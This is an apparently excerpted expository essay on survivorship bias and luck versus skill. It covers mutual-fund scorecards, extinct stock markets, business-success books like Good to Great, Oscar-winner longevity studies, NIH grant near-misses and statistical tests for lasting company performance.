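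The answer changes if we can learn something about the survivor from the failures. Stambaugh also simulated pairs of assets with the same unknown true return and kept only the better performer of each pair. On average, the survivor's true return was 2.7 points below its record, because beating an equally good rival is a sign of luck. Subtracting the full bias from a fund's record makes sense only if all funds, living and dead, have the same true return and we know nothing about it beforehand. If all funds did have the same true return, there would be no reason to prefer one to another.

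### The scorecards of 2026

S&P Dow Jones Indices, which runs the S&P 500 index of large American companies, publishes regular SPIVA scorecards comparing active funds with its indices. *Measuring the Managers* (Ganti, 2026) explains that the company starts with all the funds that existed at the beginning of a period and counts as successes only those that both survived and beat the index. On this basis, 79 per cent of active funds holding large American companies fell short in 2025. The figure for the first half of 2026 was 67 per cent, according to *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026).

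How vanished funds are treated makes little difference over a single year. Most large-company "core" funds that fell short in 2025 were still in business at the end of the year, but most of those that fell short over twenty years had closed or merged. Closures also accumulate over time in other countries. In New Zealand, only one of 118 funds disappeared in the latest period, but S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA New Zealand Year-End 2025* reports losses of 16 per cent over ten years and 47 per cent over fifteen. In Canada, S&P Dow Jones Indices found that 43.9 per cent of funds investing in Canadian shares disappeared within ten years.

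A companion report, *U.S. Persistence Scorecard* (Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, 2026), ranked American share funds by their returns over the five years to December 2020 and followed them for another five. Poor performance is still a good predictor of closure, as 23 per cent of the worst quarter merged or liquidated, compared with 10 per cent of the best.

Past performance was a poor predictor of the next five years' rankings. About 12 per cent of the funds in the best quarter finished in the top quarter over those five years, as did about 12 per cent of those in the worst. But when funds that closed, merged or changed their investment style are left out, the worst funds look more likely than the best to finish in the top quarter (23 per cent against 17). Some of the style changes may have nothing to do with performance, but the pattern resembles the false recovery among the five survivors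 in the example.

Ganti and colleagues also found that, of the large-company funds above the median in 2021, only 4.5 per cent stayed above it in each of the next four years. Tossing a coin for each fund every year would have left 6.25 per cent. They took this as evidence that success is mostly luck, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because funds that hold similar shares tend to rise and fall together. Most of the drop came in a single year, when the proportion still above the median fell from 59 per cent in 2022 to 7 per cent in 2023. By contrast, of the funds above the median in 2023, 49 per cent stayed there for the next two years, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

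Counting every vanished fund as a failure is also open to dispute, since one in ten of the best funds vanished too. Under this rule, a fund that was ahead of the index when it merged counts the same as one that closed after heavy losses. The Investment Adviser Association's *Active Management Performs Much Better Than SPIVA U.S. Scorecard States* (2026) describes a study by Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley that judges vanished funds on their performance up to the date they left. In that study, 43 per cent of the money in American share funds was in funds that beat their benchmarks over the five years to 2024, while SPIVA's success rate was 15 per cent.

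But they also gave larger funds more weight and compared active funds with real index funds, which charge fees, instead of with the indices themselves. So the two totals do not show how much of the difference comes from the treatment of vanished funds. Both sides also have an interest in the answer, because the association represents investment advisers and supported the study, while S&P earns money from the indices that index funds track.

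A researcher who tests an investment strategy on the current members of a share index omits the companies that have dropped out of it. Ranse (2025), in *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices*, examined this problem in India's NIFTY Smallcap 250. An equal investment in each of the current members would have returned 26.17 per cent a year from 2016 to 2025. Including every company that had ever belonged to the index reduced this to 21.23 per cent.

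Few of the missing companies had failed outright, since only 232 of the 1,185 that had left the index had stopped trading. Ranse splits the other 953 in half, estimating that 476 had grown too large for the index and 477 had become too small. Leaving out successful companies would normally lower the survivors' average, so the gap of nearly 5 points would be the net result of errors in both directions. The gap is also a rough figure, because Ranse had no official list of past members and reconstructed one from the value of shares traded, which can differ greatly from the value of a company.

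Tests of language models in finance also often leave out failed firms. Yet in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that only 1.2 per cent of 164 papers on such models mentioned survivorship bias.

### When whole markets disappear

The American stock market is a survivor. Shareholders in Russia lost everything after the revolution of 1917, as did many in China after 1949. Estimating the returns from owning shares from the American record alone leaves out the markets that were wiped out.

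In 1995 Brown, Goetzmann and Ross analysed how survival alone can make prices seem to drift upwards. Their argument has a simple version. Suppose that a market index moves up or down by one step each year with equal chances, and that the exchange closes for good if the index reaches zero. From a height of k steps, the chance of climbing to some distant height N before reaching zero is k/N. Among the markets that eventually reach N, the chance that the next step is upwards is therefore

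$$\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{(k+1)/N}{k/N}=\frac{k+1}{2k}$$

A surviving market that was once one step from closing must have risen the following year. Survivors go up 75 per cent of the time from two steps above zero, and 55 per cent of the time from ten. From k steps above zero, they rise by an average of 1/k of a step a year, although no market had an underlying tendency to rise. Their histories contain near-closures followed by recoveries, and an investor who studies them might conclude that markets always bounce back.

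If prices move continuously and in percentage terms, the apparent growth rate is σ²/x, where σ is the yearly volatility and x is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the current price to the price at which the market closes. With volatility of 20 per cent and a price 2.7 times the closing level, survival alone would make prices appear to grow by about 4 per cent a year.

The theory assumes that markets close after falling, and some evidence supports this. As Carhart and colleagues note, Goetzmann and Jorion found in 1999 that markets tended to disappear after their performance had drifted downward. In another paper that year, Jorion and Goetzmann compared share prices in 39 countries from 1921 to 1996. After inflation, American prices rose by 4.3 per cent a year, the highest rate of all, while the median for the other countries was 0.8 per cent. These figures leave out dividends, so they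 understate what shareholders earned.

Haitao Li and Yuewu Xu replied in 2002 that survival probably explains little of the American record, because a large bias would require an implausibly high chance of failure. A short calculation shows the force of this. Let W be the final value of an investment in a market, and let p be the chance, judged at the start, that the market survives. Even if failed markets end up worth nothing, the average over all markets is p times the average among survivors, so the survivors' average is 1/p times too high. Over T years, this inflates the yearly growth factor by

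$$p^{-1/T}$$

If half of all markets fail within a century, counting only the survivors overstates growth by about 0.7 per cent a year. For the overstatement to reach 3 per cent a year, about 95 per cent of markets would have to fail, and far fewer did in the twentieth century.

Extinct markets also make little difference to an investor who spreads money across the world in proportion to each market's size. If they made up a tenth of the total at the start, leaving them out overstates the portfolio's growth by only about 0.1 per cent a year over a century.

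These replies concern survival, but the American market did much more than survive, and picking it because it did best is a far stricter selection than picking any market that survived. If an investor puts equal sums into 39 markets, the best holding could end up worth as much as 39 times the average holding. Over a century, it could therefore grow up to 3.7 per cent a year faster than the average, even if no market ever closed. A low failure rate therefore does not make the American record a good forecast for a market chosen in advance.

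Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2022) tried to avoid both kinds of selection by using returns from 39 developed countries between 1841 and 2019, including markets that later did badly. They joined randomly chosen stretches of this history to simulate holding one country's shares for 30 years. In about 12 per cent of the simulations, the investor ended up with less than they started with after inflation. This estimate assumes that past wars and inflations in other countries are a guide to what could happen in any developed country today. But it comes closer to the risk for someone with all their savings in one country's shares, who cannot rely on gains elsewhere to offset a collapse at home.

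## Do the habits of successful companies and people explain their success?

Researchers can add a closed fund back into the average because its returns stay on file, but failed companies leave thinner records. Hardly anyone writes down how a bankrupt retailer chose its managers or ran its meetings, and few people would buy a book about it. Authors who want to explain business success therefore tend to start with successful companies.

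For *In Search of Excellence* (1982), the management consultants Tom Peters and Robert Waterman picked 43 large American companies with strong records and described eight habits they shared, such as staying close to customers. They had no comparison group, so a habit common to every company in America could have been among the eight.

Jim Collins and Jerry Porras tried to fix this in *Built to Last* (1994) by pairing each admired company with a less successful competitor. On his website, Collins explains why with an example from the Olympics. Every gold medallist has a coach, but so do the athletes who made the team and never won a medal, so having a coach does not distinguish the two. (It may still be necessary for getting to the Olympics at all, which a comparison among Olympians cannot reveal.)

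### The comparison firms in *Good to Great*

Collins's next book, *Good to Great* (2001), has a stricter rule for choosing winners. According to the book-summary site Shortform, his team looked for companies whose shares had returned no more than the market for 15 years and then at least three times the market over the next 15. Eleven companies qualified. The team paired each of them with a "direct comparison", which SuperSummary's *Index of Terms* describes as a company in the same industry that had the same opportunities and similar resources at the time of the change but did not make the same leap. For example, the team paired Wells Fargo with Bank of America, and Fannie Mae with Great Western.

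Six more companies had started the leap and then fallen back. In *How Companies Go from Good to Great to Irrelevant*, Collins credits his colleague Morten Hansen with the idea of adding them and gives the housewares maker Rubbermaid as the classic case.

These comparisons deal with the problem of the coaches. But the team chose both the winners and the comparison firms by how their shares had performed, so we cannot tell from these 28 companies how often a habit leads to success. Suppose that ten of the eleven winners had a "culture of discipline", one of the book's main findings, and so did half of the 1,435 companies in the original pool. Then about 717 companies were disciplined, and ten of them made the leap. Discipline would have made success ten times as likely, but a disciplined company would still have had only about a one in 70 chance of making the leap.

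The team also worked out what to look for as it went along. Collins describes developing ideas, testing them against the data and revising them until they fit, and he says that he always knew which companies had succeeded. Under those conditions, a clean split between the eleven winners and their eleven partners is much less surprising than it would be if someone had defined the trait in advance and judged it without knowing the results. In that case, the split would be strong evidence of a real difference, because chance would produce it only about once in four million attempts for a trait that half of all companies have, whatever their performance.

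### How a harmful practice can look useful

A difference between winners and other survivors may mislead even when it is real and accurately measured. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, the management scholar Jerker Denrell (2003) showed how a risky practice can appear to improve performance when it has no effect on the average. The practice widens the range of results, so more firms end up at both extremes. The failures then disappear from view, as with the bold policy in the example of the thousand firms, and the business press adds to the effect by paying special attention to the firms at the top.

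The bold policy had only two outcomes, but results usually vary by degrees. Suppose that returns follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, and that any firm whose return falls below c goes out of business. The average among the survivors is then

$$\mu+\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{1-\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the share of firms that fail. The second term is the survivorship bias, and a larger σ makes it larger.

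If firms fail when they lose more than 10 per cent, a cautious practice with an average return of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points has survivors that average 2.9 per cent. A bold practice with the same average but twice the standard deviation has survivors that average 10.2 per cent, so it appears to raise returns by more than 7 points although it has no effect on the true average. If the bold practice instead lowered the true average to −5 per cent, its survivors would still average 7.9 per cent, 5 points more than the cautious survivors.

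With 1,000 firms following the cautious practice and 1,000 following the harmful bold one, the results would be as follows.

| Return | Cautious firms | Bold firms | Bold firms' share of the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −10% (failed) | 159 | 401 | 72% |
| −10% to 10% | 683 | 372 | 35% |
| 10% to 30% | 157 | 187 | 54% |
| Above 30% | 1.4 | 40 | 97% |

A researcher who compares the stars with firms that merely got by will find the bold practice in 97 per cent of the stars and 35 per cent of the other firms. This comparison makes the practice look even better than studying the stars alone would. The researcher would have reason to doubt the practice only after looking at the failures, 72 per cent of which were bold.

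Denrell asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had examined failures as well as successes. They said no, because "we're interested in success" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2004).

Denrell's argument applies only to practices that increase risk. *Good to Great* recommends concentrating on the one thing a company can do best, which may well be such a practice, since a company with a single line of business has nothing to fall back on. Discipline probably makes results more predictable, and if so, the mechanism Denrell describes would make it rarer among the most successful companies.

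Leaving out the failures can also make a real benefit look smaller. If a practice raises the average by 5 points and leaves the spread at 10, its survivors average 6.4 per cent, only 3.5 points more than the cautious firms' survivors. The gap shrinks because the practice saves some weak firms that would otherwise have failed, and they pull down the survivors' average.

### What became of the companies

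If luck or risk had helped the featured companies to the top, we would expect many of them to disappoint later. The blog post *Business Advice Plagued by Survivor Bias* (Smart Bear, 2009) cites Steven Levitt, the economist who co-wrote *Freakonomics*. He found that an investor who bought shares in all eleven *Good to Great* companies when the book came out in 2001 would have done worse than the S&P 500. Fannie Mae, the mortgage company, had collapsed, and the electronics retailer Circuit City had gone bankrupt. Levitt found the same pattern for the companies in *In Search of Excellence*.

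This is better evidence against the promise of lasting success than against the habits themselves. By 2001 the eleven companies' share prices already reflected years of excellent results, so to beat the market after that, a company had to do better than investors expected. Eleven companies are also a small sample, and the financial crisis hit Fannie Mae's business directly. Still, Collins had chosen the companies by their share returns, and by that measure the group did not stay great.

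### How success colours the description

Finding the failed companies would not help much if people describe the same behaviour differently depending on how it turned out. The halo effect is the tendency to let one known fact about a person or company influence all one's other judgements of them. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Barry Staw had small groups forecast a company's finances, then told each group at random that it had done well or badly. Members of the praised groups remembered better communication, more cohesion and higher motivation. Phil Rosenzweig's *The Halo Effect* (2007) argues that much of the evidence in business books consists of descriptions by people who already knew which companies were making money.

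Collins tries to avoid this by relying on documents from before the outcome was known. This catches some false memories. For example, later accounts of Southwest Airlines attribute its success to a new kind of airline, while documents from the time show that it largely copied Pacific Southwest Airlines. But a company's current success can influence journalists even if they don't know its future. Collins's own example is the electronics maker Zenith. Journalists writing in the early 1960s could not have known that it would later decline, but they did know that it was at the top of its industry. Likewise, journalists who described the eleven winners during their 15 good years could see their share prices rising.

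Some evidence is less open to the halo effect than opinions about whether a company's culture was disciplined or merely rigid. For example, the amount a company spent on research in a given year is the same whether or not it later failed.

### Oscar winners and long lives

Studies of successful people can go wrong even when nobody is missing from the data. In 2001 the physicians Donald Redelmeier and Sheldon Singh reported that actors who had won an Oscar lived 3.9 years longer on average than performers from the same films who were never nominated (79.7 versus 75.8 years). Redelmeier suggested that winning protects actors from the stress of bad reviews.

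In nearly all their analyses, Redelmeier and Singh had counted anyone who ever won as a winner from the start. In *Do Oscar Winners Live Longer than Less Successful Peers?*, Sylvestre, Huszti and Hanley (2006) pointed out that this credits the prize with years the winner had already lived. Fifteen winners first won after the age of 65, which 145 of the non-winners never reached. In *The effect of winning an Oscar Award on survival*, Han, Small and colleagues (2011) compare Henry Fonda and Dan Dailey, who were both first nominated at 35. Dailey died at 64 without an Oscar. Fonda won at 77 and died four months later, so nearly all of his 13 extra years came before the prize.

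The statistician William Farr described the same mistake in 1843, using bishops and curates. A clergyman who dies at thirty usually dies a curate, so bishops will live longer than curates on average even if being a bishop does nothing for their health.

Sylvestre and colleagues tested how large the error could be by assigning imaginary Oscars at random to performers who were still alive. Under the original method, these "winners" appeared to live 0.8 years longer than other nominees and 1.7 years longer than performers who had never been nominated. When the researchers reanalysed the real awards, counting performers as winners only after they had won, the advantage shrank to 1.0 year over other nominees (95 per cent confidence interval −0.2 to 2.0) and 0.7 years over the never-nominated (−0.3 to 1.6). Neither difference was statistically significant.

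The fall from almost four years to about one overstates the effect of the correction, though, because the new figures cover only years lived up to 2001, while the original ones were estimates of whole lifetimes. Death rates are easier to compare. Before the correction, winners' death rate in the updated data appeared 26 per cent lower than that of those never nominated, and after it the difference was 15 per cent.

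Han and colleagues argued that health could still bias the result, because healthier performers make more films and so have more chances to win. They treated each award as a lottery among nominees of the same age with the same numbers of earlier nominations and wins. They estimated an advantage of 4.2 years, but the interval ran from −0.4 to 8.4, so there may have been no advantage.

Redelmeier and Singh returned to the question with twenty more years of data in *Long-term mortality of academy award winning actors and actresses* (2022). They updated each performer's status over time and estimated the advantage at 5.1 years, with an interval from 3.0 to 7.2. *Longevity Contests* (Hanley, 2025), by one of their critics, used a new dataset assembled from public sources. It matched each of 302 winners with the co-star of the same sex and closest age in the film for which the winner first won,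 and measured survival from the award. Winners outlived their co-stars in 95 pairs and died first in 88. Adjusting for small differences in age gave winners about 1.6 extra years. Neither difference was significant.

Hanley's comparison is easier to check because anyone can use his data, but it has only one co-star per winner, so it could easily miss a benefit of a year or two. Winning an Oscar may therefore lengthen life a little, but the original study could not have shown this, because its method produced an apparent benefit even when the prizes were imaginary.

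### Scientists who narrowly missed a grant

Successful people often credit an early failure for their success. Testing this requires comparing people who failed with otherwise similar people who succeeded. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) made this comparison in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, using young scientists who applied for R01 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which average $1.3 million over five years. Reviewers score each proposal, and the NIH funds most of those above a cut-off. Between 1990 and 2005, 561 applicants scored just above the cut-off and 623 scored just below it. Before the decision, the two groups were similar in publications, citations, experience and every other respect the researchers measured.

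Over the next ten years, the near-miss applicants who remained in the NIH system published about as many papers as the narrow winners who remained. But in the first five years, 16.1 per cent of the near-miss group's papers and 13.3 per cent of the narrow winners' papers were hits, meaning that they were among the 5 per cent most cited in their field that year. The near-miss group did better despite receiving an average of $290,000 less per person from the NIH over those five years.

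These figures cover only the scientists who stayed, and missing the grant had led some to leave. A year after the decision, the share still active was 11.2 percentage points lower in the near-miss group, and the researchers estimated that one near miss raised the chance of leaving the system permanently within ten years by 12.6 percentage points. If the weakest scientists left, those who remained would look better as a group even if they had learned nothing from failing.

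Wang and colleagues tested this by removing narrow winners until the same proportion remained in both groups. They removed those with the fewest hits and the most papers, to raise the winners' hit rate as much as possible. The near-miss group's odds of a hit were still 17 per cent higher. This is a demanding test, because the scientists who left after a near miss were probably not all the weakest. But it assumes that a near miss never leads someone to stay who would have left after winning.

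The statistical evidence is weaker than it first appears. The comparison of hit rates counts papers, and papers by the same scientist are not independent. Wang and colleagues also used the cut-off to separate the effect of missing a grant from other differences between applicants. They estimated that missing a grant increased the chance of publishing a hit by 6.1 per cent, with a p-value of 0.041, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

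It is also unclear whether failure improved the near-miss group or winning held back the other group. The researchers compared the near-miss group with applicants who had won comfortably. These clear winners had been better beforehand but were no better afterwards, which the researchers took as a sign that the near-miss group had improved. But the clear winners had also received grants, so the same pattern would appear if a grant made scientists more cautious or complacent.

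For a young scientist deciding whether to welcome failure, the relevant figure is the average for everyone who missed, including those who left. Suppose that those who left produced no more hits, and that the near-miss group was still 11.2 percentage points less likely to stay than the narrow winners. If 90 per cent of the narrow winners stayed, the near-miss group would produce about 6 per cent more hits per person who started. If only 60 per cent stayed, it would produce about 2 per cent fewer. Wang and colleagues compare their result to Nietzsche's "what doesn't kill me makes me stronger", but add that nobody should put obstacles in young scientists' way, because they would have to survive the setback first.

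### What success stories can teach

A history of one company can show how something happened, though not how often it happens. Commoncog's *Stop Worrying About Survivorship Bias With This One Weird Trick* defends reading business history as a way to learn the range of things that can happen. One example in the discussion of the essay is Epic, which makes medical-records software. Just before choosing a supplier, the health company Kaiser Permanente asked for warrants to buy Epic shares at a set price. Epic's founder, Judith Faulkner, refused and won the contract anyway.

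A founder who brought up the case had faced similar requests from large customers and wanted to know the most likely result of refusing. One case isn't enough to determine that, but it does prove that refusing doesn't always end a deal, and knowing this could stop someone from agreeing out of panic. Another reader suggested collecting several cases, including some in which granting shares had led to a joint venture and others in which it had scared off other customers. Those cases would help someone decide what to ask about a particular customer, but they still wouldn't be enough to estimate the odds.

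Critics can also use survivorship bias to dismiss any advice. Love Your Work's *Survivorship Bias's Fatal Flaw* criticizes people who respond to any entrepreneur's advice by saying that thousands of others followed it and failed. Often the person replying has not counted them. The podcast's example is Walter Tevis's 1983 novel *The Queen's Gambit*. A count of failures made in 2011 would have included it because nobody had managed to film it, but the Netflix series came out 37 years after the book, and at least 60 million people watched it.

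The podcast concludes that creative people should keep trying, because a failed book, unlike a lost game of Russian roulette, leaves its author free to write another. Repetition helps if the attempts are independent and the author can sustain them. With a 5 per cent chance each time, twenty attempts give a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. But this calculation holds whatever advice the author follows, so it can't show whether the advice is good. Tevis died before the series came out, so the novel's late success is poor evidence that persistence helps an author.

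To test whether a habit brings success, a researcher could list all the companies in an industry, have people who do not know the companies' results record which ones have the habit, and follow every company, including those that fail. Comparing the average performance, spread and failure rate of companies with and without the habit would show whether it improves performance or only makes it more variable. A randomised trial would be better still. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published one in 2013, although Collins writes that such experiments do not exist in the real world of management. The team gave free management consulting to randomly chosen Indian textile plants, whose productivity rose by about 17 per cent in the first year compared with the other plants in the trial.

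A critic who suspects that failed firms are missing from the evidence can work out how many it would take to overturn the advice. Suppose surviving firms that follow the advice earn 20 per cent, while firms that ignore it earn 10 per cent and never fail. If a failed firm loses everything, following the advice is worse on average than ignoring it once more than about 8 per cent of followers fail. If a thorough search finds far fewer failures than that, survivorship bias is not a good reason to reject the advice.

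## How long must a good record be before luck is an unlikely explanation?

Even when no failures are missing from the data, some records will be good by luck alone. Suppose that 10,000 fund managers each have an even chance of beating the market every year. The chance of beating it ten years running is 1 in 1,024, so about ten of them will do it. Among 100 such managers, there is only a 9 per cent chance that even one will. A ten-year streak in the small group is therefore some evidence of skill, while luck would have produced a few in the large group anyway. The relevant number is how many managers started, including those who have since given up.

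For one manager picked before the streak began, the chance of getting it by luck is 1 in 1,024, however many others were trying. The chance that a manager with such a streak was just lucky is a different figure, because it also depends on how common skill is. Suppose that 1 manager in 100 is skilled enough to have a 70% chance of beating the market each year. Among the 10,000 managers, about 2.8 skilled and 9.7 unskilled ones will then have perfect records, so fewer than a quarter of those records will belong to skilled managers. If 1 manager in 10 were that skilled, the share would be about three-quarters.

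### Years, variability and the number of candidates

Counting winning years ignores how much a manager won or lost by. The usual test statistic takes the average yearly excess return d (the fund's return minus the market's), divides it by the standard deviation s of those yearly figures, and multiplies by the square root of the number of years n:

$$t=\frac{d}{s}\sqrt{n}$$

By convention, a score above 2 counts as evidence of skill, because luck alone produces one only about 2 per cent of the time in a long record. A manager who beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 4 points, has a d/s ratio of 0.5 and needs 16 years to reach a score of 2. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the ratio is 0.2 and the manager needs 100 years.

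Even these figures are optimistic, because a manager whose true ratio is 0.5 will score 2 on average after 16 years, and so has roughly an even chance of scoring below 2. To have about five chances in six of scoring at least 2, the manager needs an expected score of 3, which takes 36 years (or 225 years with a ratio of 0.2).

The score of 2 is also meant for a single candidate. The simplest adjustment for many candidates, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of candidates. The table shows what is needed to keep the chance that anyone passes by luck at about 2 per cent.

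| Candidates | Score needed | Years needed with a ratio of 0.5 | Years needed with a ratio of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 16 | 100 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 49 | 307 |
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 84 | 525 |

Few careers are that long. The Bonferroni correction is strict because it guards against even one false alarm. Someone looking for companies to study may accept a few that were merely lucky. They can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of lucky cases among those that pass.

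All of this assumes that each year's luck is independent of the last. That is a fair approximation for funds' returns, but companies' profits carry over, since a company with a hit product this year will probably still be selling it next year. Denrell, Fang and Liu (2015), in *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences*, describe how misleading the assumption can be. Suppose that a company's lead over its rivals starts at zero and changes each year by a random amount, as likely to be up as down. Over ten years, the most likely results are that it is ahead in all ten or behind in all ten. One or the other happens 35 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent if each year were a separate coin toss. An even split is the least likely result, at 6 per cent. A decade in the lead may therefore be very weak evidence of skill.

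### Testing companies against luck

In 1941 the baseball player Joe DiMaggio got a hit in 56 consecutive games. The physicist Ed Purcell later calculated that baseball would have needed 52 players with lifetime averages of .350 over long careers to make even a 50-game streak likely at some point in its history. An average of .350 means a hit in 35 per cent of attempts, and only three players had done better than that over a long career. Ivey Business Journal's *Where have you gone Joe DiMaggio* uses this as a model for judging companies, by estimating what records the whole population would produce if no company were exceptional.

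Andrew Henderson, Michael Raynor and Mumtaz Ahmed used data on more than 17,000 companies traded on American exchanges between 1966 and 2006. They ranked the companies each year by return on assets (profit divided by the value of what the company owns), adjusting for industry, size and market share among other things, and split the ranking into tenths. Then they counted how often companies stayed in the same tenth or moved to another from one year to the next. A company in the top tenth had a 49 per cent chance of being there again the next year. They used these odds to simulate 1,000 histories for every company, each as long as its real one.

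Rankings tend to persist from one year to the next, which makes long runs at the top much more likely to occur by luck. With the observed year-to-year odds, the chance of spending ten years in a row in the top tenth is about one in 6,000, compared with one in ten billion if every year were independent.

For a company with ten years of data, considered alone, four years in the top tenth are enough to make luck an unlikely explanation, at 90 per cent confidence. But so many companies have ten-year records that one passing this test is more likely than not to have passed by luck. To bring that risk below 10 per cent, the company must be in the top tenth in all ten years. Longer records are easier to judge. A company with 41 years of data needs 15 years in the top tenth, and the drug maker Merck had 22.

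*How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?* (Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed, 2012), the final version of the study, extended the data to cover 1965 to 2008 and found more lasting high performers than its model of luck would produce. This held for both return on assets and Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets. So some companies probably were exceptional, but there were also enough lucky ones to fool many observers.

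The earlier analysis examined 228 companies that 11 studies of success had held up as examples, and could classify 150 of them. Of those 150, 82 passed the test for a single company and 30 passed the stricter one. None of the eight it could classify from *Good to Great* passed the stricter test. The article describes the result as 30 out of 228, which makes the books look worse than they were, because 78 of those companies were never tested. Henderson and his co-authors also say that failing the test leaves luck as a possible explanation but does not prove it.

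The benchmark may attribute too much of good companies' success to luck. Its odds come from all the companies in the data, including any that were superior, and the staying power of those companies makes lucky streaks seem more likely to last than they are. The benchmark also treats all ordinary persistence as chance, although a company may stay at the top because of a patent or a brand that its managers worked to build.

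### Nine companies out of 209

*Good, Great, or Lucky?*, a separate analysis by the statisticians Polson and Scott (2012), used 645,456 yearly records from 53,038 companies in 93 countries between 1966 and 2008. For each company and year, they estimated the expected return on assets and how much it would vary, given the company's industry, country, size, debt and market share. They then calculated how many standard deviations the company's actual return was above or below that expectation, averaged the results over its record and multiplied the average by the square root of the number of years, as in the formula for fund managers.

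They then assumed that each company belongs to one of two groups. In one, any departure from the expected return is luck. In the other, the company really is better or worse than its peers. If w is the share of companies in the second group, the chance that a company with score z belongs to the first is

$$P(\text{luck}\mid z)=\frac{(1-w)\,f_0(z)}{(1-w)\,f_0(z)+w\,f_1(z)}$$

where f₀ and f₁ show how likely the score is in each group. The calculation for the fund managers had the same form, with w set at 1 in 100. Polson and Scott did not have to guess w, because they could estimate it from the scores of all the companies together. If most scores look like noise, the estimate of w is small and every company needs a more impressive record to stand out. The correction for many candidates is therefore built into the model.

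They tested the 37,014 companies with at least five years of data. If each year's luck was independent, 1,076 had at least a 90 per cent chance of being truly superior. To allow for luck that lasts, Polson and Scott then reduced the number of years that each record counted for. If φ is the correlation between one year's result and the next, n years count as only

$$n\times\frac{1-\varphi}{1+\varphi}$$

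With a correlation of 0.5, a 30-year record is worth ten independent years. This cut the number of superior companies to 262.

The nine business books they examined included *Good to Great*, *Built to Last* and *In Search of Excellence*. Together, the books used 209 of the tested companies as case studies, and only nine of these were among the 262. The ten companies whose records stood out most before the correction included eight with good records and two with bad ones. The books mentioned only one of the ten, Merck. The others included the maker of WD-40 and a firm specialising in radiation safety.

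Nine out of 209 is a poor result, but the books included some of the 209 as warnings. A random selection of 209 companies would have included one or two of the 262, so the books did about six times better than chance. Some of this advantage may come from a preference for old, famous companies, whose long records make the test easier to pass.

Polson and Scott acknowledge several other limits. Return on assets is an imperfect measure, and the books may have been about a different kind of success (*Good to Great* used share returns). The books were a "nonscientific sample", chosen with consultants at Deloitte. The correction for lasting luck is crude. Requiring five years of data excluded 16,024 companies, which may have introduced some survivorship bias.

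The answer depends heavily on how long we assume a company's luck can last. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* cites a 2009 analysis by Scott, which found hardly any evidence that companies differ in average profitability once it allowed luck to last longer at some companies than at others. Polson and Scott's results are similar to an early version of Henderson's, but the two teams used essentially the same data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

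Other data support the view that lasting success is rare. Wiggins and Ruefli (2002), in *Sustained competitive advantage*, followed 6,772 companies in 40 industries over 25 years. Only a very small minority performed exceptionally well, and rarely for long. Workplace Insight's *What we have wrong about why some companies are more successful* (2019) reports contrasting research by Phebo Wibbens of the business school INSEAD. Earlier work had put the average successful run at about five years, but Wibbens found that an advantage can last more than three times as long in companies with what he calls "higher-order" resources. If so, some companies stay ahead long enough to pass a demanding test.

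Passing the test does not show why a company did well. Raynor and Ahmed found 344 exceptional companies among more than 25,000, according to Consulting Magazine's *The Three Rules How Exceptional Companies Think* (2013). After more than five years of research, they had found no consistent pattern in what these companies did. They arrived at the three rules of their book's title only after changing their approach, so the rules still need testing on companies that were not used to derive them.

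### When the best performers are not the most skilled

In 2012 Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed that top performers may not be more skilled on average than the people just below them. Liu and Tsay (2023) explain in *A normative theory of luck* that results in the 2012 model depend on people's merit and on how strongly early success feeds later success. In the model, people differ less in merit than in the strength of this feedback.

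A small game shows how this works. Of 4,000 players, half are skilled and have a 60 per cent chance of winning a round, while the rest have a 50 per cent chance. After the first round, a player's chance of winning is

$$w\times(\text{last result})+(1-w)\times(\text{skill})$$

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. For half of the players in each group, w is 0 and every round is a fresh contest. For the other half, w is 1, so whatever happens in the first round happens in all ten. An observer sees only the final scores.

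| Wins out of ten | Skilled players | Less skilled players | Share who are skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 606 | 501 | 55% |
| 9 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 8 | 121 | 44 | 73% |
| 7 | 215 | 117 | 65% |
| 6 | 251 | 205 | 55% |

The players with nine wins are the most likely to be skilled. Those with ten are no more likely to be skilled than those with six, because nearly all of them won once and then could not lose. Denrell makes the general point that extreme performance is a sign of strong rich-get-richer dynamics. The effect is weaker when skill varies more. If skilled players won 90 per cent of fresh rounds and the others 10 per cent, 93 per cent of the players with ten wins would be skilled.

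In the same game, surviving longer can be a worse sign. If a single loss eliminates a player, the skilled share of the survivors rises from 50 per cent at the start to nearly 57 per cent after three rounds, then falls to 55 per cent after ten. The early rounds remove more of the less skilled players, but later rounds mostly remove players whose wins were independent of one another. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) analyse this kind of reversal in *When more selection is worse*.

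Risk-taking can have the same effect without any feedback. According to Denrell and Liu, the most spectacularly successful forecaster in a large field is often the one who made the wildest prediction that happened to come true. Similarly, almost all of the star firms in the earlier example used the bold but harmful practice.

Denrell and Liu also ran an experiment on how people judge such records. Participants tended to assume that the highest scorers were the most skilled.

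Liu and Tsay give an example from pop music, based on 8,297 acts in the American Billboard chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak between 40 and 45 on average. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best prospects for their next single. Ordinary luck would explain why the top acts fell back towards the average, but not why they fell below acts that had done less well. Differences in how strongly existing popularity brings more popularity could explain that, though the chart positions alone do not show that this was the cause.

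The second best is not always better than the best. In a survey of academics, Liu and Tsay found that votes for impact dipped in the middle of the citation range, where moderately highly cited papers could receive fewer votes than papers with fewer citations.

### How far skill can still be detected

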